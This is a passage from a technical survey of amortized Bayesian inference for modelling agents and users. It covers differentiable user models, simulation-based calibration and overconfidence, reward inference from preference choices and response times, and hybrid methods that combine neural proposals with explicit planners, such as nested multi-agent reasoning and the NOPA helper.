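Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2022), in *Differentiable User Models*, state their prior explicitly, whereas in most of these experiments a reader has to infer it from a description of the simulated agents. Their prior is a probability distribution over the parameters of a cognitive model, which simulates how a person with certain abilities and limits behaves. In each round of training, they draw a user and a task, simulate the user's behavior, and train a network to predict it. An encoder turns the observed actions into a distribution over a latent vector, and a decoder uses that vector to predict actions in new states. They call the trained network a surrogate for the cognitive model. Its main advantage is speed, since earlier methods could need 700 hours of processor time to fit one such model to one person.

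Their first experiment used a ten-by-ten gridworld with one rewarding square and one harmful square. The users planned by tree search, which simulates possible sequences of moves. The prior was uniform over the positions of the two squares, search depths from 5 to 10, whether a user kept its search tree between steps, and whether it could see rewards beyond its search depth. After training on 10,000 simulated users, the best surrogate, an attentive neural process, predicted actions almost as well as an oracle that knew each user's true parameters. In one example, its predictions converged to within two squares of the reward after it observed two trajectories.

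The second experiment simulated people's eye movements as they searched an eight-item menu. The parameters were the chance of remembering the menu's layout, the duration of each fixation, and the delay in selecting an item. The surrogate predicted 93.7% of actions before seeing a complete search by the user, and 95.3% after seeing one. The oracle reached 97.0%. A predictor that used the population average for every user reached 92.1%, so most of the accuracy came from knowing what users generally do. Hämäläinen and colleagues observed that most of the simulated users had settled on a narrow set of strategies.

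They then trained the surrogate on the wrong population and found that observing a user for longer did little to make up for it. The faulty users came from a version of the cognitive model in which about 35% of eye movements went to random places. A surrogate trained only on these users predicted 85.2% of the correct users' actions at first and 86.5% after nine complete searches. When only a quarter of the training data was faulty, accuracy after nine searches was 92.6%, still lower than the correctly trained surrogate's accuracy before observing any searches.

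In the third experiment, an assistant used the surrogate to suggest submenus in a two-level menu. It cut the average search time from 4.77 to 2.59 seconds, nearly matching the 2.58 seconds for an assistant that knew the target item. The assistant thus used a prediction network to act successfully on what users wanted. However, the users were simulated from the same kind of model, and the designers already knew that every user wanted to find one item quickly, so the assistant only had to work out where that item was likely to be.

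The population has explicit parameters, but the surrogate does not output their values for an individual user. Hämäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot directly perform Bayesian inference over a predefined set of parameters. A researcher can inspect the prior, but gets the posterior only as a latent vector and a set of predicted actions.

### Wider populations and pilot data

Adding more kinds of agent to a narrow training population guards against the largest errors, as the mixed species did, but the observer then needs more evidence to identify each agent, and the network needs more training data. The proportion of each kind also still matters, as the high-cost agents show.

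Designers cannot always correct the proportions of the training population later by showing the network examples. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1, then tried to adapt them to a population with only two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. They searched for an opening sequence of inputs, including artificial ones that no coin could produce, that would prepare the network for this population. None of the sequences gave the best possible predictions, but retraining all the weights did. Observed tosses can move an even prior toward one bias but cannot split it into two separate peaks.

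Another remedy is to record a pilot group of real users, then either fit the simulator's biases to their behavior or mix the recordings into the training data. Hämäläinen and colleagues tried the second approach with their faulty menu model, using correctly simulated users in place of real ones. Adding faulty simulations improved predictions when there was data from fewer than 200 correct users, but made them worse beyond that. The model's faults were random slips, and the researchers say systematic biases still need to be studied.

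Small pilots can also miss rare types. If 2% of users dislike walking, a pilot of 50 people has a 36% chance of including none of them, and designers who copied the pilot's proportions would then leave this type out of the training population. A pilot of any size records only what people did, so the designers still have to decide whether someone who took the nearest object disliked walking or had not seen the others. These problems matter more when an observer trained on simulated rescuers or synthetic users has to predict real people.

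### Learning from the observer's own behavior

An observer can also avoid a hand-made population by learning from itself, as in the self-observation experiments of Bianco and colleagues. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to teams of agents in battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft. Each agent first trains alone. It learns to act on a goal and a belief, both represented as vectors, and trains two inverse models to recover them from its own actions, using the original vectors as labels. As a check, it feeds the recovered goal and belief back into its policy and compares the resulting actions with the original ones. It then applies the same inverse models to its teammates' actions.

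In the hardest test, the researchers replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a different training run. Averaged over eight scenarios, the median win rate was 62.7% for MetaMind and 25.9% for MARIE, a competing method that trains its agents with centralized information. MetaMind could also fine-tune its belief model on short records of a new teammate's actions.

This method still has a prior, but it comes from one agent, the observer, instead of a population of varied agents. The method assumes that others act as the observer would in their place. Wang and colleagues prove that it identifies another agent's goal if that goal is on a known list and the agent behaves enough like the observer. The proof requires the mismatch between the agent's actions and those the observer's models predict for the true goal to be less than half the gap between that goal and the closest alternative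 on the list. A teammate from another training run on the same scenario is likely to meet this condition, but a person with different habits might not.

The win rates are also weak evidence of how well the system infers preferences, because all the agents share one goal in nine of the 12 scenarios whose goals the researchers report. The researchers name the shared task and the fixed list of goals as limitations, and suggest adding confidence scores to flag unfamiliar goals.

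### Types with zero prior probability

Enough evidence can reveal a type that has a small probability in the training population, but no amount can reveal a type with zero probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, which makes the posterior zero too.

A type can be missing from the training sample without having zero probability. Among coins with evenly spread biases, a bias of exactly 0.2 may never come up, but nearby biases do, and they lead to nearly the same predictions. Genewein and colleagues see a problem only when a task requires behavior unlike anything in the training mixture, in which case the network's weights may have to change. The tree-search population had depths from 5 to 10, so a user who looks only two moves ahead could be such a case.

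Exact inference can be confident even when the true type is missing from the population. Suppose every agent in a population eats its favorite of four fruits 94% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. The observer then meets an agent from outside the population that always eats the nearest fruit, which is an apple on three boards and a pear on the fourth. Exact inference puts the probability that apples are the agent's favorite above 0.999 and treats the pear as a slip. Such a record isn't unusual, since about one ordinary agent in five slips exactly once in four meals. A well-trained network would give much the same answer, because ordinary agents produce records like this one during training.

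Other agents leave records that no member of the population would produce, and training does not constrain the network's output on those records. The excess loss, D_KL(ξ ‖ π), weights each record by its probability in training, so a record with ξ(τ) = 0 contributes nothing. Two networks could have identical losses and give opposite predictions for such an agent, both with high confidence. Ortega and colleagues note that accuracy on combinations of input and memory that never occurred in training depends on how well the network generalizes, especially when the record is longer than any it was trained on. Networks sometimes generalize well. The ToMnet predicted how agents would respond to swapped objects even when its training included no swaps, but nobody could have predicted this success from its low training loss.

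## How far learned inference departs from exact inference

The logarithmic loss can also train a network to infer an agent's hidden characteristics, θ, instead of predicting its next action. In a simulation, designers know every agent's θ, so they can give the network a record of behavior, x, and train it to return a probability distribution over θ. Scientists use the same technique, called neural posterior estimation, to fit simulators of epidemics or colliding black holes. A perfectly trained network would return the exact posterior. Real networks differ from it in several ways, and tests on simulated agents can detect only some of them.

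### Why the training objective leads to Bayes' rule

The designers draw θ from the prior P(θ), simulate a record x from P(x | θ), and repeat this many times. The network outputs a distribution q(θ | x), and training minimizes its average loss over the simulated pairs:

L(q) = E[−log q(θ | x)]

Consider one particular record. Among all the simulated agents that produce it, the values of θ follow the posterior P(θ | x), because that is what a conditional probability means. The average loss on this record is therefore

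Σ_θ P(θ | x) × (−log q(θ | x)) = H(P(θ | x)) + D_KL(P(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x))

The first term, the entropy H, is the uncertainty that remains even after exact inference, and the network cannot change it. The second term is zero if q equals the posterior and positive otherwise. The average loss over all records is therefore lowest when q(θ | x) equals P(θ | x) for every record that the simulator can produce. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for this kind of inference, calls such losses strictly proper scoring rules.

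In the fruit world, 88% of the agents that step east first are apple-seekers. A network that gives "apple-seeker" a probability of 0.88 has an average loss of 0.37 on these agents. The loss rises to 0.56 if the network is overconfident and gives 0.99, and to 0.46 if it is too cautious and gives 0.70. The network's best possible output is the posterior for the simulator's agents, with the likelihood set by how those agents plan, although the network never computes a likelihood.

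### Errors that remain after training

One source of error is that many networks output a single bell curve, which cannot match a posterior with two peaks. In the ToMnet experiment that penalizes movement, an agent that takes the nearest object either has a high penalty per move or happens to like that object. A bell curve over the penalty would be centered between the two values in the population, on a value that no agent has.

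Another source is the amortization gap, the accuracy lost by using one shared network for every case instead of fitting the distribution to each case separately. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both errors in networks that encode images as short vectors. Training such a network maximizes a quantity 𝓛[q], which is always at most log p(x), the log-probability of the image, and reaches it only if q is the exact posterior. If q* is the best distribution of the permitted form for one image, the shortfall splits into two parts:

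log p(x) − 𝓛[q] = (log p(x) − 𝓛[q*]) + (𝓛[q*] − 𝓛[q])

The first part is the approximation gap, which comes from the restricted form of the distribution, and the second is the amortization gap. The researchers found q* by optimizing the distribution for each image individually. The table gives the gaps in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, for bell curves with independent dimensions.

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
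|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified color photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap grew fastest as the images became harder to model. A larger encoder reduced it from 1.34 to 1.11 for digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 for clothing. These values do not carry over to networks that observe agents, but the error can be divided in the same way. In the planning-depth experiment of Dubey and colleagues, the hypotheses formed a short list, so a restricted form of approximate distribution is unlikely to explain why the network did so much worse than exact inference.

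A network can also be inaccurate because it was trained on too few simulations, or because the record it receives is unlike anything in its training data. More simulations reduce the first problem, but they help with the second only if they include records of that kind.

### Testing calibration with simulated agents

Exact posteriors are calibrated over the simulator's own agents. If C(x) is the region that holds 90% of the posterior probability after record x, then over many simulated pairs,

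P(θ is in C(x)) = 0.9

and the same holds at every other level. Researchers call the left-hand side the expected coverage. Coverage below 90% means that the network is overconfident, and coverage above 90% means that its ranges are wider than they need to be.

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced a test that also indicates what kind of error a method makes. For a network that infers how much an agent values apples, the test would go as follows:

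1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate the behavior of an agent with that value.
3. Give the record to the network and draw, say, nine values from the distribution it outputs.
4. Count how many of the nine are below the true value. This count, from 0 to 9, is the rank.
5. Repeat with many agents and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the network outputs the exact posterior, the true value and the nine draws all come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank. With 1,000 agents, each of the ten ranks should occur about 100 times. If the network's distributions are too narrow, the true value often lies below or above all nine draws, and the histogram is U-shaped. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. If the draws tend to be too low, high ranks are too common.

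A network can pass this test without being useful. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, point out that a method that ignores the data and always returns the prior has perfect coverage. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a network's 90% ranges contain the truth for 80% of careful agents and 100% of careless ones. If the two types are equally common, overall coverage is 90%, even though the network is overconfident about careful agents. Kühmichel and colleagues therefore describe passing as necessary but not sufficient.

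Amortization makes these tests fast because the network needs only one quick run for each simulated agent. Researchers using a method that starts afresh for each dataset have to repeat the whole inference hundreds of times.

### Overconfidence in practice

Hermans and colleagues measured the coverage of seven inference methods, two of them amortized, on seven simulators. The simulators included a toy problem, an epidemic spreading across a grid, and gravitational waves from merging black holes. For each amortized method, they trained five networks at each of several budgets, from about 1,000 to 131,000 simulations, and tested them on at least 5,000 new cases. Every method was overconfident on at least one simulator. Small budgets tended to make overconfidence worse, but large ones did not guarantee calibration. The amortized methods were generally less overconfident than the others.

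Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a single network on average, probably because the networks disagree where the training data don't determine the answer. The ensembles were still sometimes overconfident. Researchers can also correct the stated levels after training. If a network's 97% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, researchers can report them as 90% ranges, though this corrects coverage only on average over the simulator's agents.

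*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) develops two further remedies. "Balancing" adds a training constraint that favors wider distributions, and the resulting networks were often either underconfident or close to calibrated. Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over their weights instead of a single set, reduced overconfidence even with few simulations. Delaunoy prefers to err toward caution because a range that is too narrow can exclude the true value, while one that is too wide only fails to exclude false ones. Similarly, an assistant that is underconfident about what someone wants asks unnecessary questions, but an overconfident one may act on the wrong preference without asking.

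A recent test went beyond coverage and checked whether networks update as Bayes' rule requires. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, studied transformers trained on many simulated bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payoffs. Earlier theory had shown that such a transformer, under ideal conditions, acts by sampling from the exact posterior. An exact sampler would have to meet two conditions:

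- When payoffs follow a bell curve of known width, only the number of plays and the total winnings of each machine matter. Reordering the history, or changing individual payoffs while keeping each machine's total, should not change the player's choices.
- If the model simulates its own future observations, its action probabilities after them should on average equal its current ones. Otherwise, it could predict the direction in which it will change its mind.

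The transformers failed the first condition in every test. The second condition requires predicting payoffs as well, and two variants that do so failed it in all but two of the settings tested. Making the network ignore the order of the history did not remove the other violations. With 5,000 samples per test, even a small deviation would be statistically significant, so the results show that the networks are not exact but don't show that they are far off. One variant won almost as much as Thompson sampling, a standard method that samples from the exact posterior. This is compatible with the close match to Bayes-optimal behavior that Mikulik and colleagues reported, and it means that good decisions are weak evidence of exact inference.

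### Agents outside the simulator

All of these tests draw their agents from the same simulator that trained the network, so even a perfect result doesn't show how well the network handles agents the simulator cannot produce. Talts and colleagues state that their procedure checks only the computation and cannot establish that the model is rich enough to include the truth. Hermans and colleagues assumed that their simulators were correct, so the overconfidence they found is in addition to any error in the simulator.

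Exact inference also gives wrong answers when its model is wrong, but a researcher can trace the error to an assumption and change that assumption. Kühmichel and colleagues compare amortized networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard family of slower algorithms that draw samples from a posterior. If an MCMC run converges, it returns what Bayes' rule implies for the assumed model, however badly that model fits reality. On unfamiliar data, a network may return an answer that doesn't follow from any prior and likelihood, and its stated uncertainty then has no clear meaning.

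One safeguard is to compare the network's internal summary of a real record with its summaries of simulated records, and to distrust the output if the real record's summary is unusual. This can catch strange records, but not an agent of an unknown type that behaves normally, such as the nearest-fruit agent that was mistaken for an apple-lover.

Researchers have also tried to make the inference more robust. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) divides these methods into those that discard data features the simulator gets wrong, those that replace the likelihood with a less strict measure of fit, and those that model the simulator's errors explicitly. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) take the last approach in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, learning the error model from real observations whose true parameters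 are unknown. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) describes a case in which outliers made up only 10% of the data but greatly distorted a learned posterior, and proposes giving outliers less weight.

Discounting outliers has its own risk when the agents are people, because an outlier may be the best evidence of what someone likes. An example is a person who usually takes the nearest fruit but once crosses the whole board for a pear. The designers still have to decide which departures from the simulator are noise.

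### Inferring a reward from preference labels

In May 2026, Sun, Xu and Wei showed in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* how a network can give a wrong answer for an unfamiliar person even with unlimited data. They wanted a single network to infer a new person's reward function from examples of that person's choices, without retraining. Companies that train language models usually fit one reward model to the choices of many people, which ignores differences between those people.

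In their setup, a person compares two options, and φ is the second option's features minus the first's. The vector θ says how much the person values each feature, and the person chooses the second option with probability

P(z = 1 | φ) = σ(φ · θ)

where z is 1 for the second option and −1 for the first, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two options. The network is a transformer with one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that lets transformers combine information from different parts of their input. After N examples, it predicts a new choice, with features φ_new, as

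σ(m · U φ_new), where m = (1/N) Σ zᵢ φᵢ

The network thus reduces all the examples to one average, m, and multiplies it by a matrix, U, which stays fixed after training. Sun and colleagues proved that in some populations, the resulting prediction is wrong for some people no matter how many examples the network receives.

The simplest version has one feature, equal to 1 or −1. Suppose every choice is between an apple and a pear, and φ is 1 if the apple comes second and −1 if it comes first. θ is then how much more the person values the apple than the pear. Each product zφ is 1 if the person chose the apple and −1 if they chose the pear. With unlimited examples, m is therefore the share of apple choices minus the share of pear choices, which equals tanh(θ/2).

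Suppose that half the training population has θ = 1 and half has θ = −1. Apple-lovers choose the apple 73% of the time, so m is 0.46 for them and −0.46 for pear-lovers. Training sets the multiplier U to 1/0.462, or 2.16, which turns 0.46 into 1. The network is exactly right about everyone in its training population. The table shows what it predicts for other people after unlimited examples.

| True θ | m | Network's estimate, U × m | Predicted share of apples | True share |
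|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.15 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

For a person with θ = 3, the network estimates 1.96 and predicts that they will choose the apple 88% of the time, when the true rate is 95%. Since m cannot exceed 1, the estimate can never exceed 2.16, however strong the preference. If fetching the apple instead of the pear carried a penalty of 2.5 points on the same scale, an assistant using the estimate would wrongly bring this person the pear, since their true preference of 3 outweighs the penalty.

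The examples contain enough information to recover θ. Inverting the formula for m gives θ = 2 artanh(m), which is 3 for m = 0.905. The network fails because it can only multiply m by a constant, and this inverse is nonlinear. With more features, ordinary logistic regression would recover θ from enough choices, provided that the features vary in every direction. Sun and colleagues' proof covers only the one-layer linear network with its fixed readout, though they conclude that adaptation from choices alone is impossible even for expressive transformers with unlimited data. The proof does hold for wide training populations, because the population it uses includes preferences of every strength and the readout still fails for very strong ones.

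Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold. Strong preferences lead to quick choices, and with the thresholds at ½ and −½,

φ · θ = ½ × E[z] / E[t]

where t is the response time. For θ = 3, the average choice is 0.905 and the average time is 0.151, and half their ratio is 3. The ratio does the work of the missing curve, so a fixed multiplier is now enough. Sun and colleagues proved that the error then shrinks toward zero for any new θ. But the proof needs the averages for each comparison, so it requires many people with identical preferences to make the same choice.

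They tested the idea on simulated people, using both the linear network and GPT-2, a standard transformer with 124 million parameters. "Familiar" people came from the training distribution and "unfamiliar" people from a different one. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

| Network and data | Familiar people | Unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, choices only | 93.6 | 78.3 |
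| Linear, with response times | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2, with response times | 90.5 | 87.5 |

Response times improved accuracy a lot for unfamiliar people but reduced it somewhat for familiar ones. The theorem does not explain GPT-2's drop from 92.5% to 69.4%, because GPT-2 can represent curves. It may not have learned the right one because the population it was trained on didn't require it. Percent correct is also a poor measure of the error in the apple example, where the network underestimates the preference but still picks the right fruit every time. But with several features, underestimating some more than others can change which option the network picks.

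The researchers then used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, and treated a small group of them as unfamiliar. After 16 example choices, GPT-2 correctly predicted 63.1% of this group's choices without response times and 70.5% with them. For familiar people, the figures were 67.5% and 71.0%. Guessing would be right about half the time.

### Amortizing the decision-maker instead of the inference

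A network can also speed up Bayesian inference without replacing it. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues et al., 2024) studies tasks such as throwing a bean bag at a target. In its model, a person combines a noisy view of the target with prior expectations about where targets tend to be, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Finding that action is slow for most cost functions, and it has to be done again for every hypothesis about the person. The researchers trained a small network that takes a hypothesis θ and what the person saw, and outputs the best action. An ordinary MCMC algorithm then infers θ, using the network in place of the slow calculation.

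Training the network took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 posterior samples for a typical set of 60 trials took 10 seconds. For one cost function, an exact formula for the best action exists, and over 100 simulated datasets, inference with the network recovered the true parameters as accurately as inference with the formula. The network's errors are confined to computing the best action, a step that researchers can check directly. Researchers can also change the prior over θ without retraining the network, as long as they stay within the range of values used in training.

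Because the inference is nearly exact, any ambiguity that remains comes from the model and the data. If someone's throws tend to fall short, they may expect targets to be closer than they are, or they may dislike overshooting. A helper should correct the mistaken expectation but respect the preference. In simulations, Straub and colleagues could not easily separate the two, and in the posterior, a stronger dislike of overshooting went with more accurate expectations. For a similar cost function with an exact solution, the exact posterior had the same ambiguity. Adding a second level of visual blur reduced the ambiguity. With 45 trials at each of two levels, the method estimated both quantities more precisely than with 90 trials at one level, because blur makes people rely more on their expectations without changing how much they dislike overshooting.

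AVRIL, the method with poor calibration in the gridworlds of Bajgar and colleagues, uses amortization differently again. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for settings such as intensive care, where nobody can try out policies on patients. It fits two networks to one set of demonstrations. One outputs a bell curve, q, for the reward in each state, and the other outputs Q-values, which determine the predicted actions. For each recorded step from state s and action a to the next pair, s′ and a′, training maximizes

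log P(a | s) − D_KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′))

The first term favors accurate predictions of the demonstrator's actions under the Boltzmann rule. The second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior, p. The third links the two networks by pushing the drop in Q-value from one step to the next, after discounting by γ, to equal the reward for that step. AVRIL learns one set of Q-values for the whole distribution of rewards instead of solving a planning problem for each possible reward function. Its designers call this shortcut "theoretically suspect".

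AVRIL's reward network is amortized over states but not over agents. It can estimate the reward of a state that the demonstrator never visited, but it must be retrained for each new demonstrator. AVRIL is therefore not a theory-of-mind network in the sense used here, and its errors do not come from a training population.

On records from intensive care, AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the methods its designers compared it with, and a policy trained on its reward estimate did almost as well. In a gridworld, its uncertainty was greatest where the demonstrator had seldom been, as it should be. But in Bajgar and colleagues' calibration test, its uncertainty ranges were far too narrow. Such tests take a lot of computation for AVRIL because researchers have to retrain both networks for every simulated demonstrator.

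## Neural proposals checked by explicit planning

Straub and colleagues used a network to speed up planning and left the inference to an ordinary algorithm. Other researchers instead use a network to propose a few likely hypotheses from an agent's behavior, then use an explicit planner to score each one by how well it explains that behavior. This requires solving far fewer planning problems than exact inference does, and the planner's scores can correct for poor proposals.

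### Importance sampling with a learned proposal

The standard way to combine the two is importance sampling. The observer draws hypotheses from the network's distribution, q(θ | τ), and gives each draw the weight

w = p(θ, τ) / q(θ | τ)

The numerator is the prior times the likelihood, P(θ) × P(τ | θ), and computing it requires a planner. The denominator compensates for how often the network suggests that hypothesis. The estimated probability of a hypothesis is its share of the total weight, so the observer doesn't have to compute P(τ), which is the sum over every hypothesis.

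Suppose the fruit world also has a cherry in the north-east corner. The agent wants exactly one of the three fruits, each equally likely, and β is 1. The agent steps east. An apple-seeker does this with probability 0.88 and a pear-seeker with probability 0.12. For a cherry-seeker the probability is 0.50, because both possible first moves lie on a shortest path. A badly trained network nevertheless proposes the pear in six of ten draws and each of the other fruits in two.

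| Hypothesis | Prior × likelihood | q | Weight per draw | Draws | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.294 | 0.2 | 1.47 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Pear | 0.040 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 6 | 0.08 |
| Cherry | 0.167 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.33 |

The last column is the exact posterior. The network gave odds of three to one for the pear over the apple, and weighting changed these to about seven to one for the apple. Real draws seldom match q this closely, so the estimate is noisy, but it approaches the posterior as the number of draws grows.

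The weights cannot restore a hypothesis that the network never proposes. If q is 0 for the apple, 0.75 for the pear and 0.25 for the cherry, the observer gives the cherry a probability of 0.81 and the pear 0.19, however many draws it makes. The average weight, which estimates P(τ), is a partial sign of the error, because it would be 0.21 instead of the correct 0.50. But an observer that uses sampling because it cannot compute P(τ) has no correct value to compare it with.

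A milder version of the same problem occurs when the network rarely proposes a hypothesis. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that an accurate estimate takes about exp(D_KL(posterior ‖ q)) draws. When the posterior puts nearly all its probability on one hypothesis, this is roughly 1/q, so a hypothesis that the network proposes 1% of the time needs about 100 draws. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the theorem to rare events, explains that with too few draws, the estimate of P(τ) usually comes out too low because the draws that carry most of the weight have not yet appeared.

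### Waypoints for a path planner

*Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues, 2017) describes an early hybrid. Its observer infers where a simulated drone is heading from part of its path around obstacles. The observer models the drone with a type of randomized planner common in robotics. The planner grows a tree of random branches from the starting point until one has a clear line to the destination, then shortens the route. In the harder version, the drone has a 50% chance of first visiting a waypoint that could be anywhere on the map. To score a destination exactly, the observer would have to sum the probabilities of the observed path over every possible waypoint and thousands of other random choices in the planner.

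The researchers ran this planner 10,000 times on one map, with random destinations, and trained a network to recover the waypoint, a hidden step in the drone's plan, from the path and the destination. For each candidate destination, the network proposes a waypoint, the planner fills in the rest of the route, and the importance weight gives an estimate of the likelihood. An MCMC algorithm uses this estimate to accept or reject the destination. The method gave accurate results at a median of 115 milliseconds per sample, whereas two methods that chose waypoints at random were inaccurate after a similar running time.

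Cusumano-Towner and colleagues require q to be positive for every set of internal choices that could have produced the observed path. If the network meets this condition but is otherwise poor, the algorithm still converges to the right answer, but more slowly.

They also filmed two people walking among tables and estimated the probability that both were heading for the same place. The estimate rose from 0.63 after a short stretch of video to 0.82 after a longer one, matching the trend in the judgments of 30 human observers. But this test used a version without the network, so it does not show how well learned proposals work on real people.

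### Inferring how Bob infers Alice's goal

Proposals save more computation when the agents are reasoning about each other. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, using a game called Construction, which is played on a 20-by-20 board with ten colored blocks. Alice wants to put two particular blocks next to each other, which gives her 45 possible goals. Bob wants either to help or to hinder her, but he doesn't know which blocks she wants. An observer watches both and has to infer Bob's intention.

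If Bob picks up a yellow block and carries it away from Alice, he is hindering her only if he thinks she wants it. The observer therefore has to work out what Bob believes about Alice's goal at each step. Researchers describe such reasoning in levels. Alice, at level 0, considers only the board. Bob, at level 1, infers Alice's goal, and the observer, at level 2, infers Bob's goal by simulating his inference about Alice. Each level multiplies the computation, because for every hypothesis about Bob, the observer must simulate Bob scoring his own hypotheses about Alice, and each of those requires planning.

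Jha and colleagues trained their networks one level at a time, starting with the lowest. They simulated Alice acting alone and trained a network to infer her goal. They then simulated Bob interacting with her and used those records to train the next network. Once trained, a network can replace slow exact inference in generating data for the level above. They did this in a second experiment, on driving, but used exact inference to generate the Construction data.

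When the observer runs, the lower network proposes a few goals for Alice, and the planner weights them to approximate what Bob would believe about her goal. The observer then computes how probable Bob's actions would be given that belief and each of his two possible goals. It repeats this procedure at every step instead of updating old weights, because the network's proposals improve greatly as it receives more of the episode.

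There are 90 combinations of Alice's and Bob's goals. With only six weighted hypotheses, or particles, the method inferred Bob's goal about as accurately as exact inference over all 90, even though the network that proposed Alice's goals was right only about 17% of the time. That is still far better than the 2% expected by chance. If each draw has a 17% chance of being right, ten draws include the true goal 84% of the time, compared with 20% for ten random draws. Random proposals also did much worse in the experiment. Bob's goal also had only two possible values, help or hinder, and a nearly correct guess about Alice's goal may often be enough to infer it.

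Beyond six particles, accuracy stayed about the same, but the method's probabilities kept getting closer to those of exact inference, as measured by KL divergence. The extra particles added alternative explanations that fit Bob's behavior equally well. A small set of hypotheses can therefore produce the right answer but assign it an inaccurate probability.

### Cars at an intersection

In the driving experiment, three simulated cars approached an intersection. Each driver wanted to go straight, turn left or turn right, and could not see cars outside its field of view or behind buildings or other cars. A driver could also honk, which made sense if it inferred that another driver had not noticed a nearby car. The observer had to predict a car's next action. With nine particles, its predictions were nearly as accurate as those of exact inference, which needed 72 particles.

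Jha and colleagues trained a ToMnet for each experiment. In Construction, its accuracy in inferring Bob's goal rose more slowly during an episode than the hybrid's and leveled off lower. At the intersection, its accuracy fell sharply as an episode went on, while the hybrid's did not. The researchers attribute the drop to the careful coordination cars need when close together. The ToMnet never correctly predicted a honk, the action that depends most directly on what one driver believes about another's awareness.

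All the methods had learned from episodes with three cars and normal drivers. The researchers then tested them on 100 episodes with four cars and 100 in which one of three drivers paid no attention to the others. The hybrid still did much better than the ToMnet and random proposals in both tests. With the inattentive driver, its accuracy dropped slightly when it used a quarter of all hypotheses, even though its probabilities moved closer to those of exact inference. The researchers explain that considering more hypotheses made it less confident in its predictions.

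These comparisons gave the hybrid an advantage, because the same kind of planner generated the test agents and scored the hypotheses about them. The hybrid had a nearly perfect model of how every agent plans, while the ToMnet had to learn one from examples. Even the inattentive driver used the standard planner, except that it ignored other cars. Closeness to exact inference is a good measure of accuracy under these conditions, but it would be a poorer one with human drivers, who may not plan this way.

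### Help in a simulated home

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) uses a hybrid to choose actions as well as to infer goals. A helper shares a simulated apartment with a main agent doing a chore, such as setting the table or stocking the fridge. The 661 possible goals vary in the objects, their number and where they belong. A network compares the apartment's current state with its initial state and proposes 20 goals. For each one, a planner predicts the main agent's next 15 steps. The helper discards a goal when the main agent does something that isn't in the plan predicted for it. It draws 20 new goals when none are left or the 15 steps are over.

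The helper looks for a useful task that many of the surviving goals share, rather than committing to the most likely goal. It estimates the benefit by multiplying the number of steps the task would save the main agent by the fraction of goals that need it. If 15 of 20 goals require a plate from the cupboard and fetching it would save the main agent eight steps, the expected benefit is six steps. The helper then subtracts a penalty for its own effort and another for disturbing the apartment. When it is unsure which table the plates belong on, it hands them to the main agent, and it puts back objects that turn out not to be needed.

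This helper sped up chores more than every alternative except one that knew the true goal. Removing the planner's check made it significantly less useful, as did replacing the network's proposals with random ones. Ten people also controlled the main agent in 40 trials, and the three helpers tested ranked in the same order as with a simulated main agent. The speedup did not differ significantly between people and the simulation, but a test on ten episodes could easily miss a moderate difference. The participants were also doing assigned chores of the kind the network had trained on.

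NOPA's check is cruder than importance weighting. It keeps or discards each goal without dividing by the proposal probability q, so the surviving goals keep the proportions in which the network proposed them. If the network proposes the kitchen table three times as often as the coffee table and both fit the behavior, the helper treats the kitchen table as three times as likely. The network's training population therefore still acts as a prior. Because the rule is all-or-nothing, one unexpected step, such as an ordinary human detour, can also remove the true goal until the next draw.

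### Weak proposals in a word game

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) measured how well planning can make up for poor proposals. Their observer watches an agent stack lettered blocks and must guess the intended word from 145 to 807 possibilities. Instead of a neural network, a simple statistical model of spelling proposes words by completing the letters stacked so far. If "i" goes on top of "nk", the model may suggest "pink". If the agent then puts a "t" on the unused "p", the planner, unlike the spelling model, treats "pink" as unlikely, because the agent would have to move the "t" again to reach the "p".

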